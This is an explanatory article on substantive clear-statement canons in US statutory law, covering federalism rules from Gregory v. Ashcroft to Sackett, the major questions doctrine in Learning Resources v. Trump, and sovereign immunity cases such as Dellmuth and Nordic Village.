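# Substantive clear-statement canons in US statutory interpretation

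## What a clear-statement rule is and how it changes a case

Under a clear-statement rule, judges will not give a statute a certain effect unless Congress clearly provided for it. Such effects include letting people sue the federal government for money, cancelling rights that a treaty promised to an Indian tribe, and attaching new legal consequences to things people did before the statute existed. *Substantive Canons and Faithful Agency* (2010), which Amy Coney Barrett wrote as a law professor ten years before she joined the Supreme Court, lists all three. A clear-statement rule can change the outcome of a case, because a judge may conclude that a statute probably has the effect in question and still rule that it does not.

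### How a statute comes before a court

Statutes use general words, which can leave it unclear whether they cover a particular case. Lawyers have argued for decades over an imaginary law that reads "No vehicles in the park". Most people would agree that it bans a minivan, but they agree much less about a bicycle, an ambulance on call, or a Second World War truck that the city wants to mount as a memorial. *Statutory Interpretation* (Brannon 2023) gives several reasons why real statutes have the same problem. Congress may not have foreseen the situation, may have chosen broad words on purpose, or may have settled for vague ones because its members could not agree on anything more precise. Federal courts resolve these doubts only when two sides bring them a dispute and they have to decide who wins.

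The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) followed that route. A 1977 statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, allows a President who has declared a national emergency to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. In 2025 President Trump relied on it to put tariffs on goods from every trading partner. Two small businesses sued in a federal trial court in Washington. Five others and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade, which has exclusive jurisdiction over many tariff disputes. Both courts sided with the challengers, and a federal appeals court largely agreed with the trade court, with four judges dissenting. The Supreme Court took both suits to decide whether "regulate" and "importation," which are separated by sixteen other words in the Act, allowed a President to impose tariffs, not whether the tariffs were wise. In February 2026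 it held, six to three, that the Act does not authorize tariffs. It also ordered the dismissal of the Washington suit, which belonged in the trade court.

Such a ruling has effects well beyond the parties. As Brannon explains, the courts' reading of a statute generally settles its meaning unless Congress amends it.

### What judges are trying to find

Most American judges accept some version of faithful agency, the view that judges reading statutes must carry out the legislature's decisions and not their own. This view rests on the Constitution, which gives Congress, not the courts, the power to make federal law. Judges disagree mainly about how to be faithful.

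Purposivism holds that judges should read a statute to achieve what a reasonable legislator would have been trying to achieve by passing it. A purposivist asks what problem Congress was addressing and is fairly willing to look for the answer in legislative history, the committee reports and debates that preceded the vote. Textualism holds that judges should enforce what the enacted words would convey to a reasonable reader, not what legislators privately meant. Textualists point out that legislators bargain to pass bills, so an awkward phrase may be what one faction demanded in return for its votes, and a judge who tidies it up can undo the bargain.

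*Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892) is the usual example of the difference between what a law says and what legislators meant by it. Congress had forbidden anyone to bring a foreigner into the country "to perform labor or service of any kind", and a New York church had hired a pastor from England. The Supreme Court excused the church, reasoning that the hiring fell within the letter of the law but outside its spirit. Textualists consider this a mistake. As *The Incompatibility of Substantive Canons and Textualism* (Eidelson and Stephenson, 2023) describes their reasoning, legislators who had only manual labourers in mind wrote a broader law than they wanted, and judges should not narrow it for them.

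Under any theory of statutory interpretation, a judge ends up with a best reading, which is the meaning the court would give the statute after using every ordinary tool but no substantive canon.

### Linguistic and substantive canons

A canon of construction is a general rule or presumption that judges use when they read statutes. Canons come in two main kinds.

Linguistic canons, which some writers call semantic, describe how people ordinarily use words and sentences. One is the presumption that each word in a statute adds something. Brannon illustrates it with *Bailey v. United States*, about a law that set a five-year minimum sentence for anyone who "uses or carries a firearm" during a drug crime. The Supreme Court refused to read "uses" so broadly that "carries" would have added nothing. The presumption is only a rule of thumb, and the Court has conceded elsewhere that Congress often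 repeats itself, sometimes by accident and sometimes to be doubly sure.

Substantive canons favour or disfavour a legal result because of a value outside the statute. The oldest familiar example is the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the defendant. Its defenders appeal to fairness and to the principle that legislatures, not judges, should create crimes, rather than to any claim about grammar.

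Some canons are hard to classify, and Eidelson and Stephenson offer a test based on the reason for using a canon rather than its traditional label. If the reason is that the canon helps show what a reasonable reader would take the lawmaker to have said, it is not substantive in their sense. Suppose a shop manager puts up a sign reading "Everything Is On Sale". Customers ordinarily understand that the cash register is not for sale, without relying on any policy about cash registers. A presumption that American statutes apply only inside the United States might work the same way. But if a judge applies a canon because the result is good, or because Congress would have liked the result had it thought about it, the canon is substantive. When such a canon affects the outcome, the court reaches a different answer from the one the words alone would have given.

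### Tie-breakers and clear-statement rules

Substantive canons differ in how much they can change a court's reading of a statute. Some are tie-breakers, which judges use only to choose between readings that ordinary interpretation leaves about equally good. Others are clear-statement rules, under which a court will not give a statute a certain effect unless the statute clearly provides for it, even if the best ordinary reading would produce that effect. The Congressional Research Service's guide *Canons of Construction* (2025) notes that a judge may have to settle for a second-best reading under such a rule.

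Suppose Congress passes a Clean Lakes Act with this provision: "The owner of any boat that leaks fuel into a lake shall repay whoever cleans it up, who may sue in federal court for the cost." A National Park Service patrol boat leaks fuel into a lake. A marina spends $40,000 cleaning it up and sues the United States.

Suppose a judge must decide whether "the owner of any boat" in an Act includes the federal government. The word "any" supports including it. So does another section that exempts Navy ships, because that exemption would be pointless if the Act did not otherwise cover federal boats. But the Act never mentions the United States, and it requires every owner to buy insurance, which federal agencies do not normally do. The judge weighs all this and decides that the case for including the government is stronger, by about 70 to 30.

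Without a canon, the marina wins. A hypothetical tie-breaker that resolved evenly balanced doubts in the government's favour would not change the result, because 70 to 30 is not a tie. But under a clear-statement rule that bars suits against the United States for money unless Congress has clearly consented, the marina loses, even though the judge still thinks the Act probably covers the patrol boat.

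| Judge's confidence that the Act covers federal boats | No canon | Tie-breaker | Clear-statement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Interpretation gives no answer | Government wins | Government wins |
| 70% | Marina wins | Marina wins | Government wins |
| 98%, from the Act's own words | Marina wins | Marina wins | Marina wins |

Let *p* be the judge's confidence that a statute has the disfavoured effect. Ordinary interpretation gives the statute that effect when *p* is above 0.5. A tie-breaker changes the outcome only when *p* is very close to 0.5. A clear-statement rule requires *p* to exceed some higher value *t*, so it reverses the outcome whenever *p* is between 0.5 and *t*. If *t* is 0.9, that happens in a great many cases. The rule also produces more mistakes, if a mistake means departing from what the words convey. If the judge's 70 per cent is well founded, then across ten statutes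 as doubtful as the Clean Lakes Act, ordinary interpretation will get about three wrong and the clear-statement rule about seven. Anyone who defends the rule needs a reason from outside the statute for accepting the extra mistakes.

Courts do not put numbers on these judgments, and the two sorts of canon are harder to tell apart in practice than in the table. Barrett notes that judges usually describe lenity as a tie-breaker but sometimes use it to pick a less plausible reading that criminalizes less conduct. Judges also disagree about how much doubt makes a statute ambiguous. A judge who calls a statute ambiguous when the odds favor one reading 70 to 30, and then applies a "tie-breaker", has in effect applied a clear-statement rule. In Barrett's account, a court may use a canon to adopt a reading that the words allow, but never one that they rule out.

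### The four parts of a rule

Any clear-statement rule has four parts, and two rules that sound alike can differ in each of them.

One is the effect that triggers the rule. In the marina's case it is easy to identify because somebody is suing the United States for money. Other triggers are much vaguer. The Congressional Research Service's *Clear Statement Rules, Textualism, and the Administrative State* (2023) reports that the Supreme Court declined to create two new clear-statement rules for federal criminal laws, reserving such rules for statutes touching "historically or constitutionally grounded norms" that Congress would not unsettle lightly. Reasonable judges can differ over which norms those are, and finding the trigger may settle much of the case.

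Clear-statement rules vary a good deal in how much clarity they require. A court might accept a strong inference from the structure of an Act, or it might insist on words that allow no other reading.

A clear-statement rule may also limit which materials a judge can use to decide whether a statute is clear. Suppose the committee report on the Clean Lakes Act stated that the Act applies to federal boats. A judge who trusts such reports might go from 70 per cent confidence in that reading to 95. If the rule admits only the enacted text, the judge cannot consider the report, and the marina still loses even though the judge is nearly certain what Congress wanted. A clear-statement rule can therefore require both a high level of confidence and that the confidence come from the text.

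If the statute is not clear enough, the court leaves it in force but reads it more narrowly. In the example, the claim against the United States fails, but private boat owners must still pay for their spills. Under other clear-statement rules, a state escapes a federal duty, or a statute applies only to future conduct.

Judges sometimes dispute whether a canon is a clear-statement rule at all. The major questions doctrine, for example, requires an executive body to have clear authorization from Congress before it decides matters of vast economic or political significance. In *Learning Resources*, only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it. The other three thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough to defeat the tariffs. Two of the justices who relied on the doctrine also disagree about its nature. Justice Neil Gorsuch treats it as a clear-statement rule that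 protects the separation of powers, while Justice Amy Coney Barrett regards it as common sense about how people give instructions. In *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources* (Notice & Comment, 2026), Max Sarinsky counts at least five justices who do not treat it as a clear-statement rule, though three of those five reject the idea of special clarity altogether.

### Congress can answer

After the marina's defeat, Congress can amend the Clean Lakes Act to read "the owner of any boat, including the United States", and the government will have to pay the next time a Park Service boat leaks. If the Constitution itself forbade the suit, however, Congress could not allow it by statute. The marina's supporters would need a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court decision overruling the Court's own precedent. Clear-statement rules often protect constitutional values, but they go further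 than the Constitution does. As the Congressional Research Service points out, a court may read a statute narrowly to shield a state from a lawsuit even where it would not have held that the lawsuit violated the Constitution.

Legislating again is hard because a bill has to get through committees, survive a possible Senate filibuster and avoid a veto, and the coalition that passed the original Act may have broken up long ago. An amendment would probably come too late for this marina anyway, because retroactive effect has its own clear-statement rule, and courts would apply the amendment to an old spill only if Congress made that clear. Congress also can't always avoid the problem by drafting well the first time, because it may not foresee the dispute, and courts may announce a rule only after the statute has passed.

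The difficulty of passing new laws can also support a clear-statement rule. Gorsuch argues in *Learning Resources* that once the Court reads a doubtful statute as giving the President a power, Congress may find it almost impossible to take the power back, since the President can veto the attempt. A mistake in the other direction is easier to repair, because a President who wants the power will sign a bill that grants it. This is a good argument when the executive is claiming authority, but it does not apply to the marina. There the rule protects the executive branch from being sued, and if the court has misread the Act, the President can veto the correction.

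## Federalism: Gregory v. Ashcroft and Bond v. United States

Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over any conflicting state law, so Congress can override a state's choices by passing an ordinary bill. Under the federalism clear-statement rule, courts will not read a statute as altering the usual constitutional balance of power between the federal government and the states unless Congress made that intention unmistakably clear. The modern form of the rule comes from *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991), a U.S. Supreme Court case about Missouri's mandatory retirement age for judges.

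### The Missouri judges

Missouri's constitution makes most state judges retire at 70. Two of them, Ellis Gregory and Anthony Nugent, sued the governor under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, a 1967 federal law that forbids employers to dismiss workers aged 40 or over because of their age. The Act had clearly applied to state governments since 1974, but its definition of "employee" excluded elected officials, their personal staff, their immediate advisers, and any "appointee on the policymaking level". A governor had appointed both judges, and voters had later retained them in yes-or-no elections. If judges counted as policymaking appointees, the Act did not protect them.

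The governor argued that judges make policy whenever they develop the common law, the rules that courts build up case by case. The judges replied that the exception is listed between personal staff and immediate advisers, and so should cover only people who work closely with an elected official. On that view, it would cover a governor's budget director but not a judge.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for five justices, conceded that the phrase was "an odd way for Congress to exclude judges". Under ordinary interpretation this would have helped Gregory and Nugent a good deal, because a drafter who wanted to exclude judges could simply have said so. O'Connor held that it did not matter, because the Court would apply the Act to judges only if Congress had made it clear that they were included.

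That choice of question decided the case. The Court treated doubt about whether an exception applied as doubt about whether the Act covered judges at all, and ruled against the judges on that basis. Since the Act covered state employees in general, one might have expected Missouri to have to show that the exception applied. As with the marina's claim, a judge could think that the Act probably protected the plaintiffs and still rule for the state. O'Connor added that Congress need not mention judges by name, so long as their coverage is "plain to anyone reading the Act".

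O'Connor gave two main reasons. First, a state defines itself as a sovereign partly by deciding who may hold its offices, and Congress does not readily interfere with that decision. Second, in *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), the Court had largely stopped enforcing limits on Congress's power to regulate the states under the Commerce Clause, which covers interstate trade, and had left the states to protect themselves through their influence in Congress. She reasoned that courts should therefore be certain Congress had decided to regulate the states, because states can't fight a provision in Congress if nobody there knows it affects them.

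The Supreme Court took the phrase "unmistakably clear" from its cases on state immunity from suit. It also noted that its reading avoided a possible constitutional problem, which is a separate ground for reading a statute narrowly. The scholars Anthony Bellia and Bradford Clark have since defended the federalism canons on historical grounds.

### Justice White's objection

Justice Byron White, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed that the two judges should lose but rejected the new rule. He pointed out that the immunity cases concerned whether a statute applied to the states at all. Here Congress had explicitly named the states as employers, and the parties disagreed only about the details. He thought the majority had read the Act backwards, since it protected every employee it did not expressly exclude. Eight years earlier, the Court had applied the Act to state game wardens, although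 the Act does not mention them either.

White also thought the rule too vague to use. He asked whether it protected only a state's power to set qualifications for its officials or all "state governmental functions," since the majority had used both descriptions. He also asked whether judges could still consult a statute's purpose and history if its coverage had to be plain to anyone reading it. He warned that if states could escape any duty Congress had not spelled out, Congress would have to draft long lists of the state activities it meant to regulate.

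O'Connor partly answered the charge about details by accepting that the Act plainly covers every state employee who is clearly outside the exceptions, such as a game warden. *Gregory* therefore narrowed the Act much less than White's argument suggests. But it left his question about scope open, and later cases have made that question harder to answer.

The rule may not have changed the result. White found judges to be "on the policymaking level" by ordinary interpretation, as most lower courts had. He relied partly on an earlier debate about the same words in another statute, where a senator had complained that the bill made no exception for state judges shortly before Congress added an exception. Justice Harry Blackmun, who dissented with Justice Thurgood Marshall, drew the opposite conclusion from the same complaint, arguing that a Congress responding to a worry about judges would have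 mentioned them. The five justices in the majority never said which reading was better, and their rule did not require them to.

### A felon, two guns and a missing comma

O'Connor drew on *United States v. Bass* (1971), a Supreme Court case that did not concern how states run their own governments. Federal prosecutors had won the conviction of a man with a New York felony record for possessing a pistol and a shotgun. The statute punished any felon who "receives, possesses, or transports in commerce or affecting commerce" a firearm. Prosecutors had not tried to connect either gun with interstate commerce, because they read the last five words as applying only to "transports".

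Blackmun, dissenting in this case too, thought the grammar favoured the prosecutors' reading. He wrote that someone who says he would like a cat, a dog, or a cow that jumps over the moon is not asking for a cat that jumps. Marshall, writing for the majority, replied that this reading would make the law odd, because it would ban all gun possession by felons but only interstate transport, although almost anyone who transports a gun also possesses it. Some of the sponsor's speeches supported the government. But the Senate had passed the provision as a last-minute amendment, with no hearings and no committee report, and Marshall concluded that the statute was ambiguous.

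Marshall resolved the ambiguity with two canons: lenity, which favours criminal defendants, and the rule that courts will not read a statute as significantly changing the federal-state balance unless Congress conveys that purpose clearly. States can punish felons for having guns, and the government's reading would have made a federal crime of conduct that states ordinarily police. Marshall explained that a clear statement assures courts that the legislature "has in fact faced" the critical matters. That explanation, which courts still quote, treats the rule as a check on whether Congress paid attention. There was good reason to doubt that it had, because Congress had barely discussed the amendment.

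*Bass* was a milder decision than *Gregory*. Marshall had already found the defendant's reading of the text somewhat better, so the canon confirmed an interpretation he was inclined to adopt. He also kept the practical effect small, because to convict a felon of *receiving* a gun, prosecutors would need to show only that the gun had previously crossed a state line.

### The poisoned doorknob

The decision in *Gregory* depended on a vague exception, and the decision in *Bass* depended on loose grammar. The statute in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* (2014) was worded broadly, and it was much harder to find words in it with two meanings.

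Carol Anne Bond learned in 2006 that her best friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. According to The Washington Post, Bond obtained toxic chemicals, some of them over the internet, and tried to poison Haynes 24 times over the following months by putting them on her doorknob, car and mailbox. Haynes suffered only a minor burn on her hand. Local prosecutors did not pursue the poisoning and suggested that Haynes call federal officials. Postal inspectors then set up surveillance and identified Bond.

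Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which Congress had passed to carry out an arms-control treaty. She pleaded guilty to possessing a chemical weapon but kept her right to appeal (Congressional Research Service, 2014). She argued that the Constitution did not let Congress punish a local assault merely because the United States had signed a treaty.

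The Act defines a "chemical weapon" to include any toxic chemical, unless the person intends it for a purpose the Act permits, such as a peaceful one. A "toxic chemical" is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its effect on life processes. Bond's chemicals could do that, and poisoning a rival is not a peaceful purpose. Read literally, the definition covers her conduct and much else. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS reads chemical weapons statute narrowly, avoiding constitutional issue* (2014) cites a lower court's remark that the law could turn any kitchen cupboard into a chemical weapons store.

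All nine justices voted to set aside the chemical-weapons conviction. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six, did so by interpreting the statute. He applied the principle from *Gregory*, as *Bass* had, to crimes that states usually handle. Courts could insist on a clear indication that Congress meant to reach purely local crimes before reading the Act's expansive language to cover them. He found no such indication. An ordinary speaker would not say that Bond had used a chemical weapon, and her chemicals had little in common with those that had led nations to make the treaty.

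Roberts still had to address the statutory definition, since a legislature can define a term to mean something that ordinary speakers would not. He held that the definition was ambiguous, and wrote that the ambiguity "derives from the improbably broad reach of the key statutory definition", the serious consequences of reading it without limits, and the lack of any apparent need to do so. Having found the definition ambiguous, he could use the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" to narrow it.

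### Can plain words be ambiguous because they reach too far?

Justice Antonin Scalia thought that judges should first decide what a statute's words mean and only then consider the consequences, and that the majority in *Bond* had reversed this order. The ABA Journal's *Romantic-rival injury attempt isn't covered by federal chemical-weapons law, SCOTUS says* quotes him accusing the majority of letting a statute's effect on the federal-state balance make clear text ambiguous. He mocked the resulting principle: "Whatever has improbably broad, deeply serious, and apparently unnecessary consequences … is ambiguous!"

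Scalia would have held that the Act clearly covered Bond and was unconstitutional as applied to her, because Congress's power to carry out treaties does not extend that far. Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito agreed that the Act reached her but could not constitutionally be applied to her. Bond would have won under either approach, but Roberts's opinion left Congress free to amend the Act to cover local poisonings expressly, and the Court would then have to decide the constitutional question. No such amendment could have brought her conduct within the treaty power under Scalia's reasoning.

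Roberts's method is defensible because listeners often use consequences to work out what a speaker meant. Customers who see an "Everything Is On Sale" sign, for example, don't try to buy the cash register. *Why Can't Consequences Create Ambiguity?* (Dorf on Law, 2014) discusses the general question. Someone who hears that a friend has been arrested for possessing a chemical weapon does not picture a bottle of drain cleaner. Congress may well also not have thought about quarrels between neighbours when it legislated about nerve gas, in which case the reason Marshall gave in *Bass* applies.

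But this defence would be stronger if the statute did not define the term. Legislatures write definitions so that readers will not have to rely on what a term ordinarily suggests. A comment from Marquette University Law School argues that this definition's breadth looks like the clear statement the majority said was missing. The textualist criticism of *Holy Trinity*, the case about the English pastor, also applies here, since a legislature with one problem in mind may still enact a law that covers others.

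Roberts's opinion in *Bond* also relied on the intrusion on the states twice, partly to find the statute unclear and then to resolve the doubt. In *Gregory* and *Bass*, the Court used the states' interests to resolve doubt only after finding the language unclear for ordinary reasons. If judges may regularly follow *Bond*'s approach, broad language will seldom be clear enough, however plain it is. Congress would have to mention the particular intrusion, which comes close to requiring the long lists that White feared. Dorf on Law warned that Roberts may have planted a "time bomb", a freestanding rule for every federal law in an area that states traditionally regulate.

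### Wetlands and private property

Nine years later, in *Sackett v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2023), the Court went further. Michael and Chantell Sackett had begun filling their lot near Priest Lake, Idaho, with dirt to build a house. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told them that the lot contained wetlands protected by the Clean Water Act, which covers "the waters of the United States". All nine justices sided with the couple, but Justice Alito wrote for only five of them. He held that the Act covers a wetland only if it has a continuous surface connection to a body of water that the Act also covers, so that it is hard to say where the water ends and the wetland begins.

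Alito began with the text and then argued from federalism against the EPA's broader test. He wrote that Congress must use "exceedingly clear language" to significantly alter the balance between federal and state power or the government's power over private property. The New Republic's *The Supreme Court Is Honing a New Weapon Against Federal Agencies* traces this formula to an earlier opinion by Thomas about land crossed by national trails. Thomas cited only *Gregory* for it, and *Gregory* did not concern private property. The private-property trigger therefore had very little precedent behind it, and it matters a great deal because most environmental laws limit what people may do with their land.

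Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues agreed that the Sacketts should win but rejected Alito's test. The Act refers to wetlands "adjacent" to covered waters. The New York Sun's *Supreme Court's Effort To Define 'Water' Unleashes Flood of Controversy* quotes her as saying that, in ordinary English, one thing is adjacent to another if it is nearby or touching. A wetland behind a sand dune can therefore be adjacent to a lake, but the majority's test would normally exclude it. Kagan called the test a "pop-up clear-statement rule" and saw it only as a reaction against an ambitious environmental statute. E&E News' *'Thumb on the scale'* reports that she compared it with the Court's use of the major questions doctrine against the EPA a year earlier.

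She added that clear-statement rules, when they apply at all, resolve ambiguity, and that "adjacent" was not ambiguous. Her version of the rule is weaker than the one in *Gregory*, where a fairly small doubt was enough to defeat what may have been the better reading.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *Sackett v. EPA and the Presumption Against Federal Alteration* makes a related criticism. It argues that courts have traditionally used clear-statement rules mainly to protect constitutional values, whereas Alito used one to protect landowners' position under the common law. Federalism is a constitutional value, and the Act itself declares a policy of preserving the states' primary responsibility for land and water. The American Bar Association's *Does Sackett Bring Clarity to Waters of the United States* notes that the majority relied on that policy. The criticism is stronger against the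 property half of the formula. The Constitution requires the government to pay for land it takes, but that does not explain why every significant limit on using land should need exceptionally clear words. McGarity, in *When Canons Can Corrupt*, treats federalism, property rights and major questions as three separate triggers that the Court now uses against federal agencies.

### What is the usual balance?

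Courts can most easily tell whether the canon applies in a case like *Gregory*, where a federal statute may control whom a state chooses for its own high offices. It is harder in cases like *Bass*, *Bond* and *Sackett*, where the federal law applies to private people and a court has to decide whether the law regulates a field that usually belongs to the states.

Ilya Somin argues in *A False Dawn for Federalism* (2006) that the Court has no workable baseline for deciding whether a statute upsets the constitutional balance between the states and the federal government. The Constitution is one possible baseline, but Somin thinks *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), which upheld a federal ban on marijuana that patients grew at home for their own medical use, left Congress's commerce power almost without limits. If Congress may regulate nearly anything, the balance is whatever Congress decides, and no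 statute can upset it.

The other possible test is whether states have traditionally regulated the subject. Somin replies that few fields remain free of federal involvement, and that Congress already legislates extensively on education, crime and land use, the standard examples of state subjects. Thomas Merrill, who defends the rule, concedes that no formula is possible and recommends relying on historical experience and common sense. Somin doubts that judges with different politics will draw the same lessons from either. He also doubted that the rule would survive *Raich*. It has, but neither *Bond* nor *Sackett* provided the general test he found missing.

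History can give a baseline for a single field. In *Sackett*, Thomas wrote separately to argue that Congress had used long-established terms for federal power over navigable waters. As The Volokh Conspiracy explains, he took the traditional limits of that power from an 1871 case. A judge who starts from 1871 will see federal protection of a roadside wetland as a dramatic change. But the Clean Water Act was half a century old by 2023, and a judge could just as easily treat decades of federal wetlands regulation as normal.

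Much also depends on how a judge describes the subject being regulated. A judge could describe Bond's conduct as a local assault or as the use of toxic chemicals that nations had agreed to ban, and the Sacketts' conduct as building a house or as filling in a wetland near a lake. Each description is accurate, but the first in each pair makes the federal law look far more intrusive.

The Court has sometimes declined to use the rule where it seemed to fit. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the federal government wanted to punish doctors who prescribed lethal drugs under Oregon's assisted-suicide law. The rule seemed to apply because states have traditionally regulated medicine. The majority ruled for Oregon and remarked that Congress had shown no intention of altering the federal-state balance to that extent. But it said it was "unnecessary even to consider the application of clear statement requirements",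 because ordinary interpretation and common sense were enough.

The wetlands cases are more awkward because they concern the same words in the same statute. In 2001 the Court relied on federalism when it refused to extend the Clean Water Act to isolated ponds merely because migrating birds used them. Five years later, in *Rapanos v. United States*, landowners challenged federal control of wetlands 11 to 20 miles from the nearest navigable water. Somin points out that Scalia's opinion for four justices rested mainly on the text and used the federalism canon only in case the text was ambiguous. Justice Anthony Kennedy, whose vote decided the case, rejected even that limited use. By 2023 five justices required "exceedingly clear language", though Congress had not changed the words "the waters of the United States".

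## Sovereign immunity: when a government can be sued

The rule that defeated the marina protects governments from suits they have not agreed to. Unlike the federalism rule, it seldom divides judges over whether it applies. Most disputes are about how explicitly Congress must allow a suit.

### Why governments start out immune

Sovereign immunity is the doctrine that nobody may sue a government without its consent. Nagle (1995), in *Waiving Sovereign Immunity in an Age of Clear Statement Rules*, reports that most accounts begin with the English notion that the king can do no wrong. The Constitution does not mention immunity for the federal government, but the Supreme Court had recognised it by 1821. In 1882 the Court decided a suit by Robert E. Lee's heirs over the family's Arlington estate, which the government had taken for a national cemetery. It conceded that nobody had ever given the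 reasons for the doctrine, and that judges had simply treated it as settled. Most academics who have written about the doctrine since then want it abolished. Its defenders answer that damages come out of public money, and that Congress should decide how to spend it.

State immunity has a firmer basis in the Constitution's text. The Eleventh Amendment, which dates from the 1790s, stops federal courts from hearing suits against a state by citizens of another state or of a foreign country. In *Hans v. Louisiana* (1890), the Court extended this protection to suits by a state's own citizens, although the Amendment does not mention them. Indian tribes have their own immunity because they were governments before the United States existed. Foreign governments long received immunity as a courtesy, and courts mostly followed the State Department's advice on when to grant it. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities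 Act of 1976 made this immunity statutory and listed exceptions for judges to apply.

Only Congress can waive the federal government's immunity. A state can waive its own, and Congress can sometimes abrogate it, which means removing it without the state's consent. Since *Seminole Tribe v. Florida* (1996), Congress has generally been able to do this only under its power to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment, so even a perfectly clear statute may not abrogate a state's immunity. Congress can abrogate tribal and foreign immunity by ordinary statute. Judges often write "waiver" when they mean abrogation.

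Congress must express a waiver of federal immunity unequivocally in the statute's text, and courts read the waiver's scope narrowly, so consent to one remedy does not imply consent to another. To abrogate a state's immunity, Congress must make its intention "unmistakably clear in the language of the statute", and the Court requires much the same clarity in statutes that remove tribal or foreign immunity. By contrast, Nagle notes that courts presume a full waiver when Congress gives a federal agency the power to "sue and be sued".

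### Two disability statutes

Douglas Scanlon, who had diabetes and no sight in one eye, alleged that a California state hospital had refused to hire him because of his disabilities. He sued under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which bans disability discrimination in any programme that receives federal money. A 1978 amendment gave victims a remedy against "any recipient of Federal assistance", which literally covered California because it received such assistance.

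In *Atascadero State Hospital v. Scanlon* (1985), five Supreme Court justices held that a statute's general permission to sue recipients of federal aid did not abrogate states' immunity. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that states, given their constitutional role, "are not like any other class of recipients of federal aid". He gave two reasons for requiring unmistakable language from Congress. Abrogation upsets the constitutional balance between the states and the federal government, so courts should be certain that Congress wanted it. A court that finds an abrogation also enlarges its own jurisdiction, which it should do only on the clearest indications.

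Justice William Brennan wrote in dissent that state governments had received over $31 billion from the federal government in the year Congress was considering section 504. He found it incredible that Congress had meant to leave the states out. He thought the special drafting rules were hurdles to keep disfavoured suits out of federal court and had nothing to do with finding out what Congress intended. Powell did not really dispute that Congress had probably meant to include the states, a question his rule made irrelevant.

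The statute in the Supreme Court's *Dellmuth v. Muth* (1989) came closer to allowing suits against states. Russell Muth wanted Pennsylvania to repay the private-school fees of his son Alex, who had a learning disability. The Education of the Handicapped Act let any party aggrieved by the official hearing process "bring a civil action" in state or federal court, and it imposed duties on states throughout. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five justices, agreed that this made states logical defendants, but he called that "a permissible inference" and ruled for Pennsylvania because the evidence had to be "both unequivocal and textual". Committee reports and speeches could not help, since judges did not need them if the text was clear and could not use them to fix it if it was unclear.

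Brennan, again in dissent, objected that the Court was applying a new standard to a provision Congress had passed in 1975. The Court was then still willing to consult legislative history and draw inferences from a statute's structure, so Congress could have foreseen the new standard only with "a particularly effective crystal ball". Kennedy answered that Congress was unlikely to have studied the law of immunity and then dropped "coy hints". This answer is weak because a legislature that believed ordinary drafting was enough had no reason to think it was hinting.

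Justice Antonin Scalia joined Kennedy's opinion but added one sentence, which turned out to be a better guide to the later cases than the opinion itself. He understood the ruling to let Congress subject states to damages through clear text that mentioned neither immunity nor the Eleventh Amendment. On the same day, in *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas Co.*, he supplied the fifth vote for holding that the federal toxic-waste statute, as amended in 1986, clearly made states liable.

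### Consent to a suit but not to damages

Other statutes plainly allowed some claim against a government but left unclear whether the claim could lead to an award of money. Courts decided those cases by reading the scope of the waiver of immunity narrowly.

An officer of a bankrupt company, Nordic Village, used $20,000 of its money to pay his own federal taxes. The company's bankruptcy trustee asked the Internal Revenue Service to return the money. Section 106(c) of the Bankruptcy Code provided that, "notwithstanding any assertion of sovereign immunity", any Code provision containing the words "creditor", "entity" or "governmental unit" applied to governments. The provision on recovering such payments contained one of those words. But in *United States v. Nordic Village, Inc.* (1992), seven Supreme Court justices held that Section 106(c) did not waive immunity from money claims.

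Scalia, writing for the majority, pointed out that the same subsection also said a court's "determination" of an issue would bind governments. A court could read the two halves together to mean that it could declare what a company owed in taxes but could not order the government to pay anything. It could also read the opening words, "except as provided in subsections (a) and (b)", as making those earlier and narrower waivers the only route for money claims. Scalia did not have to show that either reading was the best, because the trustee lost as long as they were plausible. This test is harder to meet than one requiring a judge to be 90 per cent confident, since an ingenious lawyer can often construct a second plausible reading of a provision that nearly everyone would read the same way.

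*Lane v. Pena* (1996) also concerned section 504. The United States Merchant Marine Academy dismissed James Lane, a first-year student, after he learned that he had diabetes. Congress had by then extended the ban on discrimination to programmes "conducted by any Executive agency", including the Academy. A court ordered his reinstatement, which the government did not dispute. But the remedies section covered violations by a recipient of federal assistance or a "Federal provider of such assistance", and an agency running its own academy is not providing assistance. The Supreme Court therefore refused him damages. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor admitted that the statutory scheme was "somewhat bewildering", but the Court resolved the gap in the government's favour, even though an ordinary reader might have suspected careless drafting.

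*FAA v. Cooper* (2012) concerned which damages Congress had agreed to pay, since nobody doubted that it had agreed to pay some. The Privacy Act of 1974 makes the United States liable for "actual damages" when an agency intentionally or wilfully breaks certain of its rules. Stanmore Cooper, a pilot, concealed his HIV from the Federal Aviation Administration but disclosed it to the Social Security Administration when he applied for benefits. After the agencies compared records, he sued for humiliation and mental anguish. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, found that lawyers sometimes use "actual damages" to include emotional harm and sometimes only for financial loss, so the Court had to choose the narrower meaning. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that distress is the main injury from most invasions of privacy and that the ruling therefore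 left many victims with nothing.

States have benefited from the same method. The Religious Land Use and Institutionalized Persons Act of 2000 lets prisoners obtain "appropriate relief against a government", and in *Sossamon v. Texas* (2011) a Texas inmate sought damages for restrictions on his worship. The Court had to decide whether Texas had consented to pay damages by accepting federal prison money on the Act's terms. Justice Clarence Thomas held that it had not, because "appropriate" depends on context and damages may well be inappropriate when the defendant is a sovereign. Nine years later, in *Tanzin v. Tanvir*, he wrote for a unanimous Court that the same phrase in a sister statute did allow damages when the defendants were federal officials who would pay personally.

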